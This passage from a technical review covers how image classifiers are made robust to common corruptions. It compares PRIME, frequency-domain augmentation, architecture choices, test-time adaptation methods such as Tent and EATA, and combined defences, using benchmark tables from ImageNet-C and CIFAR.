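Each family has a setting for strength and another for smoothness. Within those limits, Modas and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Because nobody knows which corruptions will occur, any other choice would favour some alterations over others without a reason. The random coefficients in all three families are Gaussian, because the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given average and spread. Modas and colleagues set the strengths by eye rather than by this principle, making them as large as possible while the object remained recognisable.

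Much like AugMix, PRIME applies several random chains of transformations to an image and averages the results with the original, using random weights. On ImageNet, PRIME reduced ResNet-50's mCE to 57.5, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training, 65.3 for a published AugMix network and 60.4 for DeepAugment. Clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, training took 1.27 times as long as usual, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix.

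Modas and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on those 100 classes with each family separately. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Transformations | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Spectral | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Spatial | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
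| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

The colour curves raised accuracy on noisy images by 40 points, although PRIME adds no noise. Its colour transformation uses sine terms with $n$ up to about 500, and curves that oscillate this fast turn invisible differences in a smooth surface into strong speckle, which to a classifier is much like noise. With a single term where $n=125$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.600 and 0.604 start about one brightness step apart. The first stays at 0.600 because $\sin(75\pi)=0$, while the second drops to 0.504 because $\sin(75.5\pi)=-1$.

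Modas and colleagues show that mixed images can look almost the same as particular test corruptions. Spatial changes can produce something like zoom blur, and spectral changes can imitate changes in brightness and contrast. Using another network's features, they also measured the distance from each ImageNet-C corruption to the nearest of 100 altered copies. On average, this distance was less than half as large for PRIME as for AugMix. These results support the second explanation for why varied training works, that it produces images resembling the test corruptions.

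An engineer can also prepare PRIME images before training. The ResNet-18 reached 67.2% accuracy on corrupted images when trained with four altered copies of each picture, compared with 68.8% when trained with new alterations generated throughout training.

### Augmentation in the frequency domain

The methods so far mostly change pixels, colours or positions. A newer group changes the waves that make up an image, from broad gradations of light to fine detail. One motive comes from the AugMix study, in which Hendrycks and colleagues added single waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network could handle low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% on high-frequency ones. Training with AugMix made the network far more resistant to medium- and high-frequency waves.

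Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2024, argue that pixel-based alterations affect only some frequencies, and they describe several methods meant to cover the rest. APR-SP exchanges the amplitudes of two images (the strength of each wave) and keeps the phases (the position of each wave). It aims to make the network depend on phase, which is less affected by noise and other corruptions. HybridAugment++ exchanges only the high-frequency part. VIPAug alters the phase, but only slightly for the strongest waves, which carry the most important information. AFA adds randomly chosen waves to each colour channel and needs less computation than AugSVF, an earlier method that adds waves within the AugMix procedure.

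Which corruptions count as unseen depends on the training method. ImageNet-C-bar, the test set chosen to be dissimilar to ImageNet-C, includes single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. A network trained on images with added waves has already seen something very similar, so its accuracy on those two types is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

### What each method assumes about unseen corruptions

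The table shows each method's effect on ResNet-50. The baselines differ, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The figures for AugMix, DeepAugment and PRIME are those Modas and colleagues list.

| Method | What it varies | mCE | Clean error (%) | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Choice and blend of simple operations | 76.7 → 65.3 | 23.9 → 22.5 | About 20% more time, plus more passes for the consistency loss |
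| Stylized ImageNet (joint training) | Texture and colour | 76.7 → 69.3 | 23.9 → 25.4 | Stylising every image; twice as many images |
| AutoAugment (overlap removed) | Operations chosen by search | 80.6 → 72.7 | 23.9 → 22.8 | The search |
| DeepAugment | Weights and signals of two networks | 76.7 → 60.4 | 23.9 → 23.3 | Two distorted copies of every image |
| PRIME | Filters, warps and colour curves | 76.7 → 57.5 | 23.9 → 23.0 | About 27% more time |
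| AdA (four networks) | Weights, searched for the worst case | 82.4 → 75.0 | 25.1 → 26.8 | Repeated passes through two networks |

Stylised training relies on the assumption that corruptions damage texture more than shape. AugMix and PRIME rely on a broad enough mixture of basic changes coming close to whatever corruption occurs. DeepAugment and AdA rely on the same assumption about the outputs of altered networks, and AdA also relies on the assumption that training on the worst of these outputs prepares the classifier for milder ones.

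Calian and colleagues state the bet formally for DeepAugment and AdA. Training must be able to produce every corruption that will occur in use, and none of the training alterations may change the correct label. If both conditions hold, an idealised version of either method becomes error-free as the amount of data grows. They also give a version for incomplete coverage. Let $q$ be the share of future corruptions that training covers, and $\gamma$ the share of images so close to the boundary between two classes that a harmless alteration could tip them over. With unlimited data and perfect training, the error is then at most

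$$\gamma+(1-q).$$

If training covers 90% of future corruptions and 2% of images are borderline, the bound is 12%. The bound allows for total failure on the other 10% of corruptions, so it gives no guarantee for them.

To test how far coverage holds in practice, researchers tried to reproduce the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C by adjusting the weights of EDSR and CAE. Both networks could imitate most types well, but not snow or brightness. The researchers adjusted the weights separately for each image, using the corrupted version as a target and only a mild penalty on large changes. This was easier than covering the corruptions in training, so the result shows that the networks can produce such images but doesn't guarantee that training will include them.

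Training on varied images does not prepare a network for every kind of unfamiliar image. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tests classifiers on images of objects generated by a diffusion model. Stylised training, AugMix, DeepAugment and adversarial noise training all lower the mCE on ImageNet-C, but networks trained with them were about as accurate as an ordinary network on the generated images, or less accurate.

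## Changing the network: architecture, size and normalisation

Training on varied images helps most with corruptions that resemble those variations. A change to the network doesn't have to target particular corruptions, so it could in principle help with all of them. Researchers have tried new arrangements of layers, larger networks, fixed first layers, and networks that adapt to the images they receive. Their results are hard to judge because a new design usually comes with a new training method, and either can explain a better score.

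### Architectures compared in 2019

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, they compared many of the networks then in use. Clean error is in percent, and a dash means they give no figure.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
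| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| MSDNet | 24.6 | 73.6 | – |
| Multigrid | 24.6 | 73.3 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |
| CondenseNet | 26.3 | 80.8 | – |
| CondenseNet, pruned further | 28.9 | 84.6 | – |

ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet's mCE but not on its relative mCE. Some later designs did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so its advantage can't come from better accuracy in general.

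MSDNet and Multigrid are multiscale networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over its input to produce feature maps, each recording where one pattern occurs. An ordinary network shrinks these maps every few layers, so only its last layers cover the whole object. A Multigrid network keeps maps of several sizes in every layer, and the next layer combines them. Coarse maps suffer less from noise because averaging a block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that a network can suppress pixel noise better when it uses this coarse view of the whole object together with fine detail. Multigrid did clearly better than ResNet-50 on noisy images, which fits this explanation, but it also beat MSDNet on them, so using several scales is not enough by itself.

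DenseNet and ResNeXt rely on what Hendrycks and Dietterich call feature aggregation. In a ResNet, each block computes a correction $F_l$ and adds it to its input:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l).$$

ResNeXt splits the correction into many parallel branches, typically 32, and adds them all. DenseNet gives each layer the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block, side by side:

$$x_l=F_l([x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{l-1}]).$$

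Both designs give later layers more than one representation of the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich think that this redundancy and greater capacity keep the network stable when corruption disturbs some of its features, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Redundancy would also explain the poor results of CondenseNet, a compact relative of DenseNet that saves computation by removing connections. Its clean error was only slightly higher than DenseNet-121's, but its mCE was more than seven points higher, and heavier pruning made both worse. Small size alone is not the problem, since DenseNet-121 itself has only about 8 million parameters, a third as many as ResNet-50. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also cite later work in which sparse networks, which have many connections missing, were more robust than their dense versions, so the way a network is made small seems to matter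 as much as its size.

### Anti-aliasing and a fixed front end

Many networks shrink feature maps by keeping every second value, which can create false patterns. If a row of a map alternates between 0 and 1, the result is either all zeros or all ones, depending on where the row starts, so moving the image by one pixel changes the result completely. This effect is called aliasing, and fine-grained noise can cause it too.

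Anti-aliased downsampling blurs the map slightly before shrinking it. If each value is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, every entry in the alternating row becomes 0.5, and the starting point no longer matters. The best-known version is BlurPool. Wang and colleagues list it at an mCE of 58.1 with ResNet-50, which would be one of the largest gains from any single change. But that figure may be a raw error rate. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a raw error of about 61%, so the gain would then be about three points instead of more than 18. Their table contains a similar mistake, with one method's error on corrupted images listed in the column for clean error.

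VOneNet, which Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first layer of a network with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the brain's cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its filters are Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade towards the edges. In simplified form,

$$g(u,v)=e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2s^2}\cos(2\pi fu+\varphi),$$

where $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them, $s$ sets the size of the patch, $f$ the number of stripes and $\varphi$ their position. The designers drew these settings from measurements of neurons in monkeys, and training never changes them. Some units keep only positive filter responses. Others combine two filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart, $\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$, so that the response hardly depends on the exact position of an edge. The front end then adds random noise that grows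 with the response, as it does in real neurons, and passes the result to an ordinary network.

The idea is attractive for unseen corruptions because the front end does not depend on any set of altered images, but its measured benefit is small. When Yang, Shi and colleagues reproduced the method for *Suppress and Diversify*, it reached 40.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. GaborNet, another network built on Gabor filters, reached only 37.5%.

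### How much of the gain comes from training

Networks from the 2020s have much lower mCEs than those of 2019, but they are also trained differently. The modern recipe that Yang and colleagues tested runs for 600 epochs instead of 90. It adds TrivialAugment, Mixup, random erasing of parts of the image, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. It also uses softened labels and a running average of the weights. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results under both recipes, with parameter counts from Wang and colleagues' survey. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design choices from transformers.

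| Network | Training | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Ordinary | 25.1 | 77.4 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Modern | 25.6 | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Modern | 25.1 | 81.1 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Modern | 28.6 | 82.5 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Modern | 88.6 | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

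ConvNeXt-Base has an mCE on ImageNet-C 23.1 points lower (better) than the ResNet-50 of 2019. The training recipe alone accounts for 10.2 of these points, lowering ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5. Switching to ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is about the same size, accounts for another 5.6, and moving to the larger ConvNeXt-Base accounts for the last 7.3. This split is approximate because the details of the recipe may differ between networks. The 5.6 points credited to architecture are especially uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured an mCE of 55.5 for ConvNeXt-Tiny with different weights, so training the same network differently can change its score as much as switching architectures.

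The ResNeXt rows are better evidence that architecture improves robustness. ResNeXt-50 beats ResNet-50 by about four points under either recipe, with slightly fewer parameters, although this lead is about half the 8.5 points reported in 2019. It keeps most of the lead on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, as one would hope from a change that involves no altered images.

Part of the recipe's benefit probably comes from the overlap between TrivialAugment and the test corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error fell most on contrast, from 71 to 46, and next most on fog, from 66 to 49, but rose on pixelation, from 77 to 81. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the recipe lowered the mCE by 13.3 points on ImageNet-C-bar, more than on ImageNet-C. The recipe helped MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, less. Its mCE fell only from 86.2 to 86.1 on ImageNet-C, although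 it fell by 4.4 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

Across 35 networks, Wang and colleagues found that the mCE fell steadily as the number of parameters rose to about 100 million, but very little after that. For example, MaxViT-L has nearly 80% more parameters than MaxViT-B, but its mCE is only half a point lower.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and updates its description of each patch with a weighted average over all the others. The weights depend on the content of the patches, a mechanism called attention. A transformer can therefore use information from the whole image in its first layer, while a convolutional layer combines information only within small neighbourhoods. Using the whole image could help when a corruption destroys local detail.

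The studies that Wang and colleagues review disagree about whether transformers are more robust to common corruptions than convolutional networks. One found them about as robust as ResNets, and another found them more robust than BiT, a family of large ResNets. A third found that transformers were more robust to corrupted patches but easier to fool with adversarial ones. In the survey's own tests, the networks with the lowest mCEs were transformers, and size was not the only reason. MaxViT-B had an mCE of 46.5, compared with 52.9 for ResNeXt-101, which has slightly more parameters. But Wang and colleagues used ready-made weights, so the networks differed in training as well as architecture.

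The most closely matched pair in their results is Swin-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network. Both have about 88 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Swin-B had an mCE of 44.7 and ConvNeXt-B 47.1, although ConvNeXt-B was slightly more accurate on clean images. This 2.4-point difference is much smaller than the 24.3-point difference between two transformers, ViT-B/16 at 61.8 and BEiTv2-B at 37.5, which have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their training. An engineer choosing between ready-made networks should therefore compare the measured scores of particular weights and give little importance to whether the network uses attention.

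Convolutional networks can also adopt parts of the transformer design. Wang and colleagues cite a modified ResNet whose changes include first cutting the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Its raw error on ImageNet-C was 43.8%, well below the ordinary ResNet-50's, but they give no result for the ordinary design trained the same way.

### Keeping the stable filters

Yang and colleagues looked for robustness inside the network. They call the route from the image to one feature map a pathway, and measure how much a corruption $h$ disturbs its output $z$ relative to the change in the image:

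$$D=\frac{\|z(x)-z(h(x))\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}.$$

In a ResNet-18, the share of features with a low $D$ shrank from layer to layer. An experiment tested whether stable features matter by keeping either the more stable or the less stable half of the pathways in the first stage, setting the rest to zero, and then training a new output layer on clean images. Accuracy fell less under corruption when the more stable half remained.

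Their method, Suppress and Diversify, acts on the first stage of the network early in training:

1. Between epochs, the program compares each filter's output on clean images and on copies with altered contrast and added noise. It scores the whole set of filters by how similar the outputs are, with a bonus for later epochs because later filters tend to separate the classes better.
2. After five rounds, it takes the best-scoring set and keeps the more stable half of its filters.
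3. It fills the empty places with altered copies of the filters it kept. It shuffles the channels of each copy, then flips or transposes it.
4. It freezes these filters, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

The result is a fixed front end, as in VOneNet, but the filters come from the network's own training. The method adds almost no time to training and none to inference.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
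|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.1 → 77.4 | 66.7 → 63.0 | 69.4 → 70.2 |
| VGG-19 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 72.1 → 72.5 | 86.1 → 78.5 | 82.0 → 78.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

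The mCE on ImageNet-C fell for every network in the table. Clean accuracy usually fell too, by one to two points, but it rose for VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. Yang and colleagues suggest that pathways stable under corruption may suppress features useful on clean images. Their gains on small transformers were only about one point.

For the ResNet family, the benefit is much smaller on ImageNet-C-bar, and ResNeXt-101 did slightly worse there. This may be partly because the filters were selected using images with noise and contrast changes, both of which are in ImageNet-C. With the modern recipe, about four fifths of ResNet-50's improvement came from the three noise types and pixelation, while snow, fog and brightness got worse. But selecting with noise isn't essential. On a ResNet-18 with 32.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, selecting with noise and contrast gave 34.9%, and selecting with smooth, low-frequency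 disturbances gave 34.8%. Random colour changes gave only 33.2%. Across eight random seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, always above the baseline.

### Re-estimating batch normalisation

Test-time adaptation updates parts of a deployed classifier using the unlabelled images it receives, whereas the methods so far finalise the network before deployment. It adapts to whatever corruption those images contain, so nobody has to predict it.

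The simplest form uses batch normalisation, a standard component that keeps features on a common scale. For each feature $z$, it computes

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. In use, the network normally relies on values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored from training. Fog or noise can move a feature's true mean far from the stored one, and every later layer then receives input on the wrong scale. The program can correct this by measuring the mean and variance again on the new images.

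A few images give an unreliable estimate, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combine the stored mean $\mu_s$ with the new mean $\mu_t$:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

Here $n$ is the number of new images, and $N$ is the number of images the stored mean counts as. Suppose the stored mean is 0 with $N=16$, and $n=8$ foggy images have a mean of 3. The combined mean is $(16\times0+8\times3)/24=1$. A feature value of 3, typical in this fog, is now two units above the mean instead of three. With 64 foggy images, the combined mean would be 2.4, and most of the shift would disappear. The program combines the variances in the same way.

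Adapting to all the images of one corruption and severity lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. With eight images at a time it fell to 65.0, and with a single image to 71.4. All 25 architectures that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, often by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) similarly raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% with a small number of images, such as 32.

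These results suggest that many useful features survive corruption and only end up on the wrong scale. They do not show that batch normalisation causes the weakness. Schneider and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes the statistics separately for each image. Its mCE of 72.4 was better than the unadapted network's but much worse than the adapted one's. The benefit of adaptation disappeared for networks pretrained on billions of web images.

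Scores with and without adaptation are not directly comparable. The benchmark normally presents each image alone, while an adapting network receives a batch of images with the same corruption and can use the batch to get information about that corruption. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores.

### Tent and EATA

Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, goes a step further and trains the network during use. Without labels, it cannot tell whether a prediction is right, so it tries to make predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

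$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, the program re-estimates the means and variances, makes its predictions, and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the entropy. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, so most of what it learned in training stays in place.

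Minimising entropy can work because confident predictions are more often correct and corruption tends to raise entropy. Averaged over all severities of ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone. But lower entropy does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that gave every image the same label with full confidence would have an entropy of zero.

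EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, tries to learn only from suitable images. It skips an image if the entropy of its prediction exceeds 40% of the maximum, since an uncertain prediction is a poor guide. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, because they would teach the network little. Finally, it adds a penalty,

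$$\lambda\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

which keeps each adjustable parameter $\theta_i$ near its original value $\theta_i^0$. The weight $\omega_i$ is large for parameters that matter on clean images, so that the network does not forget how to classify them. On the most severe Gaussian noise, selecting images lowered the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.0%, with fewer than half as many training steps.

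The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Niu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 in 2022, restoring the original network before each new corruption type. The averages for these tests are calculated from their results for the 15 types. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the corruptions in sequence, without access to the training data. Both teams used batches of 64 images.

| Adaptation | 2022, with resets (%) | 2026, in sequence (%) |
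|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | – |
| Re-estimation | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Tent | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| EATA | 47.8 | 42.1 |

The methods rank in the same order both times, and all of them score far above the unadapted 18.0%. The starting network also matters a lot. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that a successor to EATA reached 65.9% at severity 5 with a vision transformer, which was also reset before each corruption.

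### When adaptation fails

These results depend on three conditions that a real camera may not meet: the images arrive in large batches, each batch has one type of corruption, and the classes are well mixed. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, traces many failures to batch normalisation, where breaking any of these conditions distorts the new mean and variance.

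**Mixed corruptions.** If half the images in a batch are foggy and half are noisy, their average statistics fit neither group. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Updating the parameters can greatly reduce accuracy. On a mixture of all 15 types at severity 5, Niu and colleagues (2022) found that Tent reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, while EATA raised it to 26.6%. At severity 3, Tent raised accuracy slightly, from 39.8% to 41.5%.

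**Small batches.** With one image at a time and severe Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, while the unadapted network scored 2.2%. Niu and colleagues raised Tent's accuracy to 29.5% by keeping the last 64 images in memory and adapting to all of them. This works only if recent images share the same corruption.

**Skewed classes.** A roadside camera may record almost nothing but lorries for an hour. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics then subtracts the features that lorries share, as if they were background. Updates that lower entropy can make the bias worse, because the network learns from its own predictions. *STAG* (2024) calls this confirmation bias, and reports that a correction to the updates improved Tent's accuracy by up to 7.33% on average under such conditions.

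In the 2022 experiments, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell towards zero after three corruption types in a row without resets, while EATA remained stable through all 15. Tent did not collapse in Yang and colleagues' 2026 tests, so the outcome evidently depends on the settings too. Resetting the network after every batch is safe but loses the benefit of adapting over many batches. With these resets, Tent averaged about 31% accuracy at severity 5, less than re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone achieved.

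Group normalisation and the similar layer normalisation in transformers avoid part of the problem because they never mix statistics from different images. Niu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with these components adapted more reliably, but a ResNet-50 with group normalisation still collapsed on severe Gaussian noise and began to give nearly every image the same label. Just before the collapse, the updates suddenly became very large. SAR, the method Niu and colleagues propose, therefore leaves out images whose predictions have high entropy and looks for parameter values at which a large update does little harm. It also tracks the average entropy and restores the original parameters if this falls too low, because a collapsed network is almost always very confident. Anyone who deploys an adapting classifier needs a safeguard like this, because adaptation changes the network after it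 has been tested.

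## Combining defences and their cost in clean accuracy

No single defence brings ResNet-50 close to its clean accuracy on corrupted images, so there is reason to combine several. The gains from two defences don't add up in full, because the second has fewer errors left to remove. A fairer baseline assumes that each defence removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. AugMix, which blends simple image operations, lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.3, leaving 85%. DeepAugment, which passes images through damaged networks, leaves 79%. If the two worked independently, 67% would remain, an mCE of 51.4. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 53.6 for the pair, slightly worse than this estimate.

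The table applies this yardstick to four pairs on ImageNet-C, all with ResNet-50. Lower is better throughout.

| Pair | Measure | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | mCE | 76.7 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| PRIME + DeepAugment | mCE | 76.7 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Suppress and Diversify + AugMix | mCE | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
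| Adversarial noise + stylised images | Raw error (%) | 60.8 | 49.6 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 44.7 |

Every pair of defences does better than either defence alone. Modas and colleagues' combination of PRIME and DeepAugment has the lowest mCE but falls furthest short of the yardstick, so the benefits of these two probably overlap the most.

Suppress and Diversify slightly exceeds the yardstick, perhaps because it changes the network's first filters while AugMix changes the images. (AugMix scores 72.8 in that row and 65.3 in the first because the training runs differed.) Combining the two also lowers the mCE on ImageNet-3DCC, a test set with 12 corruptions based on 3D effects, from 70.3 for AugMix alone to 68.3. But on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, *Suppress and Diversify* reports a slight rise in mCE, from 74.8 to 75.4.

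Rusak and colleagues combined stylised images with the version of adversarial noise training that produces small clumps of noise. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.0% with adversarial noise, 46.6% with stylised images and 50.6% with both, so the combined gain was almost the sum of the separate gains. On the three noise types, accuracy calculated from their averages was about 64% with adversarial noise alone and 61% with both. Stylised images made up 30% of each batch, which reduced the share of noisy images and halved the share of clean ones to 25%.

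Combining DeepAugment and AugMix also helps on real blurry photographs, though less than on artificial blur. The pair cut ResNet-50's average error from 65% to 45% on the four artificial blurs of ImageNet-C, and from 58.7% to 51.7% on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. On the Flickr photographs, the error was 54.2% with DeepAugment alone and 54.4% with AugMix alone.

Results on small images are less encouraging. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that an augmentation protects a network if some of its altered images stay very close to the originals. On CIFAR images, AugMix meets this condition, but DeepAugment and a style-transfer augmentation do not. They therefore predict that adding AugMix to either one will help a lot, and that combining DeepAugment with style transfer will help little.

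On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 59.1% with ordinary training, 42.6% with AugMix, 62.3% with DeepAugment and 70.9% with style transfer. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment gave an error of 43.5%, and combining it with style transfer gave 49.1%. Both pairs did worse than AugMix alone, but Yoo and Yoon count them as large gains because they compare each pair with its weaker member. DeepAugment and style transfer together gave 53.5%, which was better than either method alone or ordinary training, contrary to the prediction.

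### Generated images with borrowed textures

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combines two augmentations that each rely on another neural network. A diffusion model generates extra labelled training images, and style transfer repaints some of the real and generated images in the style of randomly chosen paintings. Generated images often have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, so Siedel and colleagues reasoned that repainting would replace the textures and leave the shapes for the classifier to learn from.

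The style transfer works on feature maps. A network converts the picture $c$ and the painting $s$ into feature maps, and the program gives each of the picture's maps the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. Generated images replace a fixed share of the real ones in every epoch, so the number of training images stays the same.

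Repainting makes the generated pictures much worse by the usual measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the features of generated pictures, with mean $\mu'$ and covariance $C'$, with those of real ones:

$$\mathrm{FID}^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\big).$$

On CIFAR-100, FID (lower is better) rose from 3.3 when none of the generated pictures were repainted by style transfer to 13.1 when half were and 41.1 when all were. Yet classifiers did best on clean images when 40% of the generated pictures were repainted, and best on corrupted images when 50% were. Siedel and colleagues expected the worse FID scores because style transfer replaces the statistics that FID compares, in a similar feature space. The result is mainly a reason not to use FID to choose training data.

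They also trained a WideResNet with every combination of generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each picture. TinyImageNet contains small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Added to training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
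| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Generated images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer, TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| Generated images, TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| Generated images, style transfer | 81.3 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100, style transfer and TrivialAugment provide nearly all the robustness, and generated images add only 1.5 points. On TinyImageNet, generated images add 3.6 points on corrupted images and 5.0 on clean ones. However, the diffusion model for TinyImageNet was trained on ImageNet, a far larger dataset, so some of that gain may come from the additional real data.

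With 600 epochs of training and the best extra augmentations for each dataset, accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C (the abstract's figure; the results table gives 50.15%). NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% with equally long training. Clean accuracy was also higher than NoisyMix's on all three datasets.

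The advantage over simpler combinations is much smaller on corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones. In the 300-epoch runs on CIFAR-100, the best version of the method scored 62.7% on these corruptions, compared with 62.5% for a mixture of TrivialAugment, noise and Mixup. On TinyImageNet the method kept a clear lead, scoring 44.7% against 40.4%.

Adding other augmentations to the method gives mixed results. Random erasing and noise, excluding the noise types used in the test, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet. Mixup and CutMix, which combine different images and their labels, lowered both clean and corrupted accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 2.7 points. AugMix's consistency loss tripled the number of images per step, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and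 fell by 2.9 on TinyImageNet.

### Why combinations fall short

Some combinations of augmentations distort the image too much. Designers often set each augmentation close to the strongest level at which the object remains recognisable, so adding a second can make the object unrecognisable. The network then trains on a label that the image no longer supports. Siedel and colleagues found that generated CIFAR images gave better clean accuracy when each received either style transfer or TrivialAugment, rather than both.

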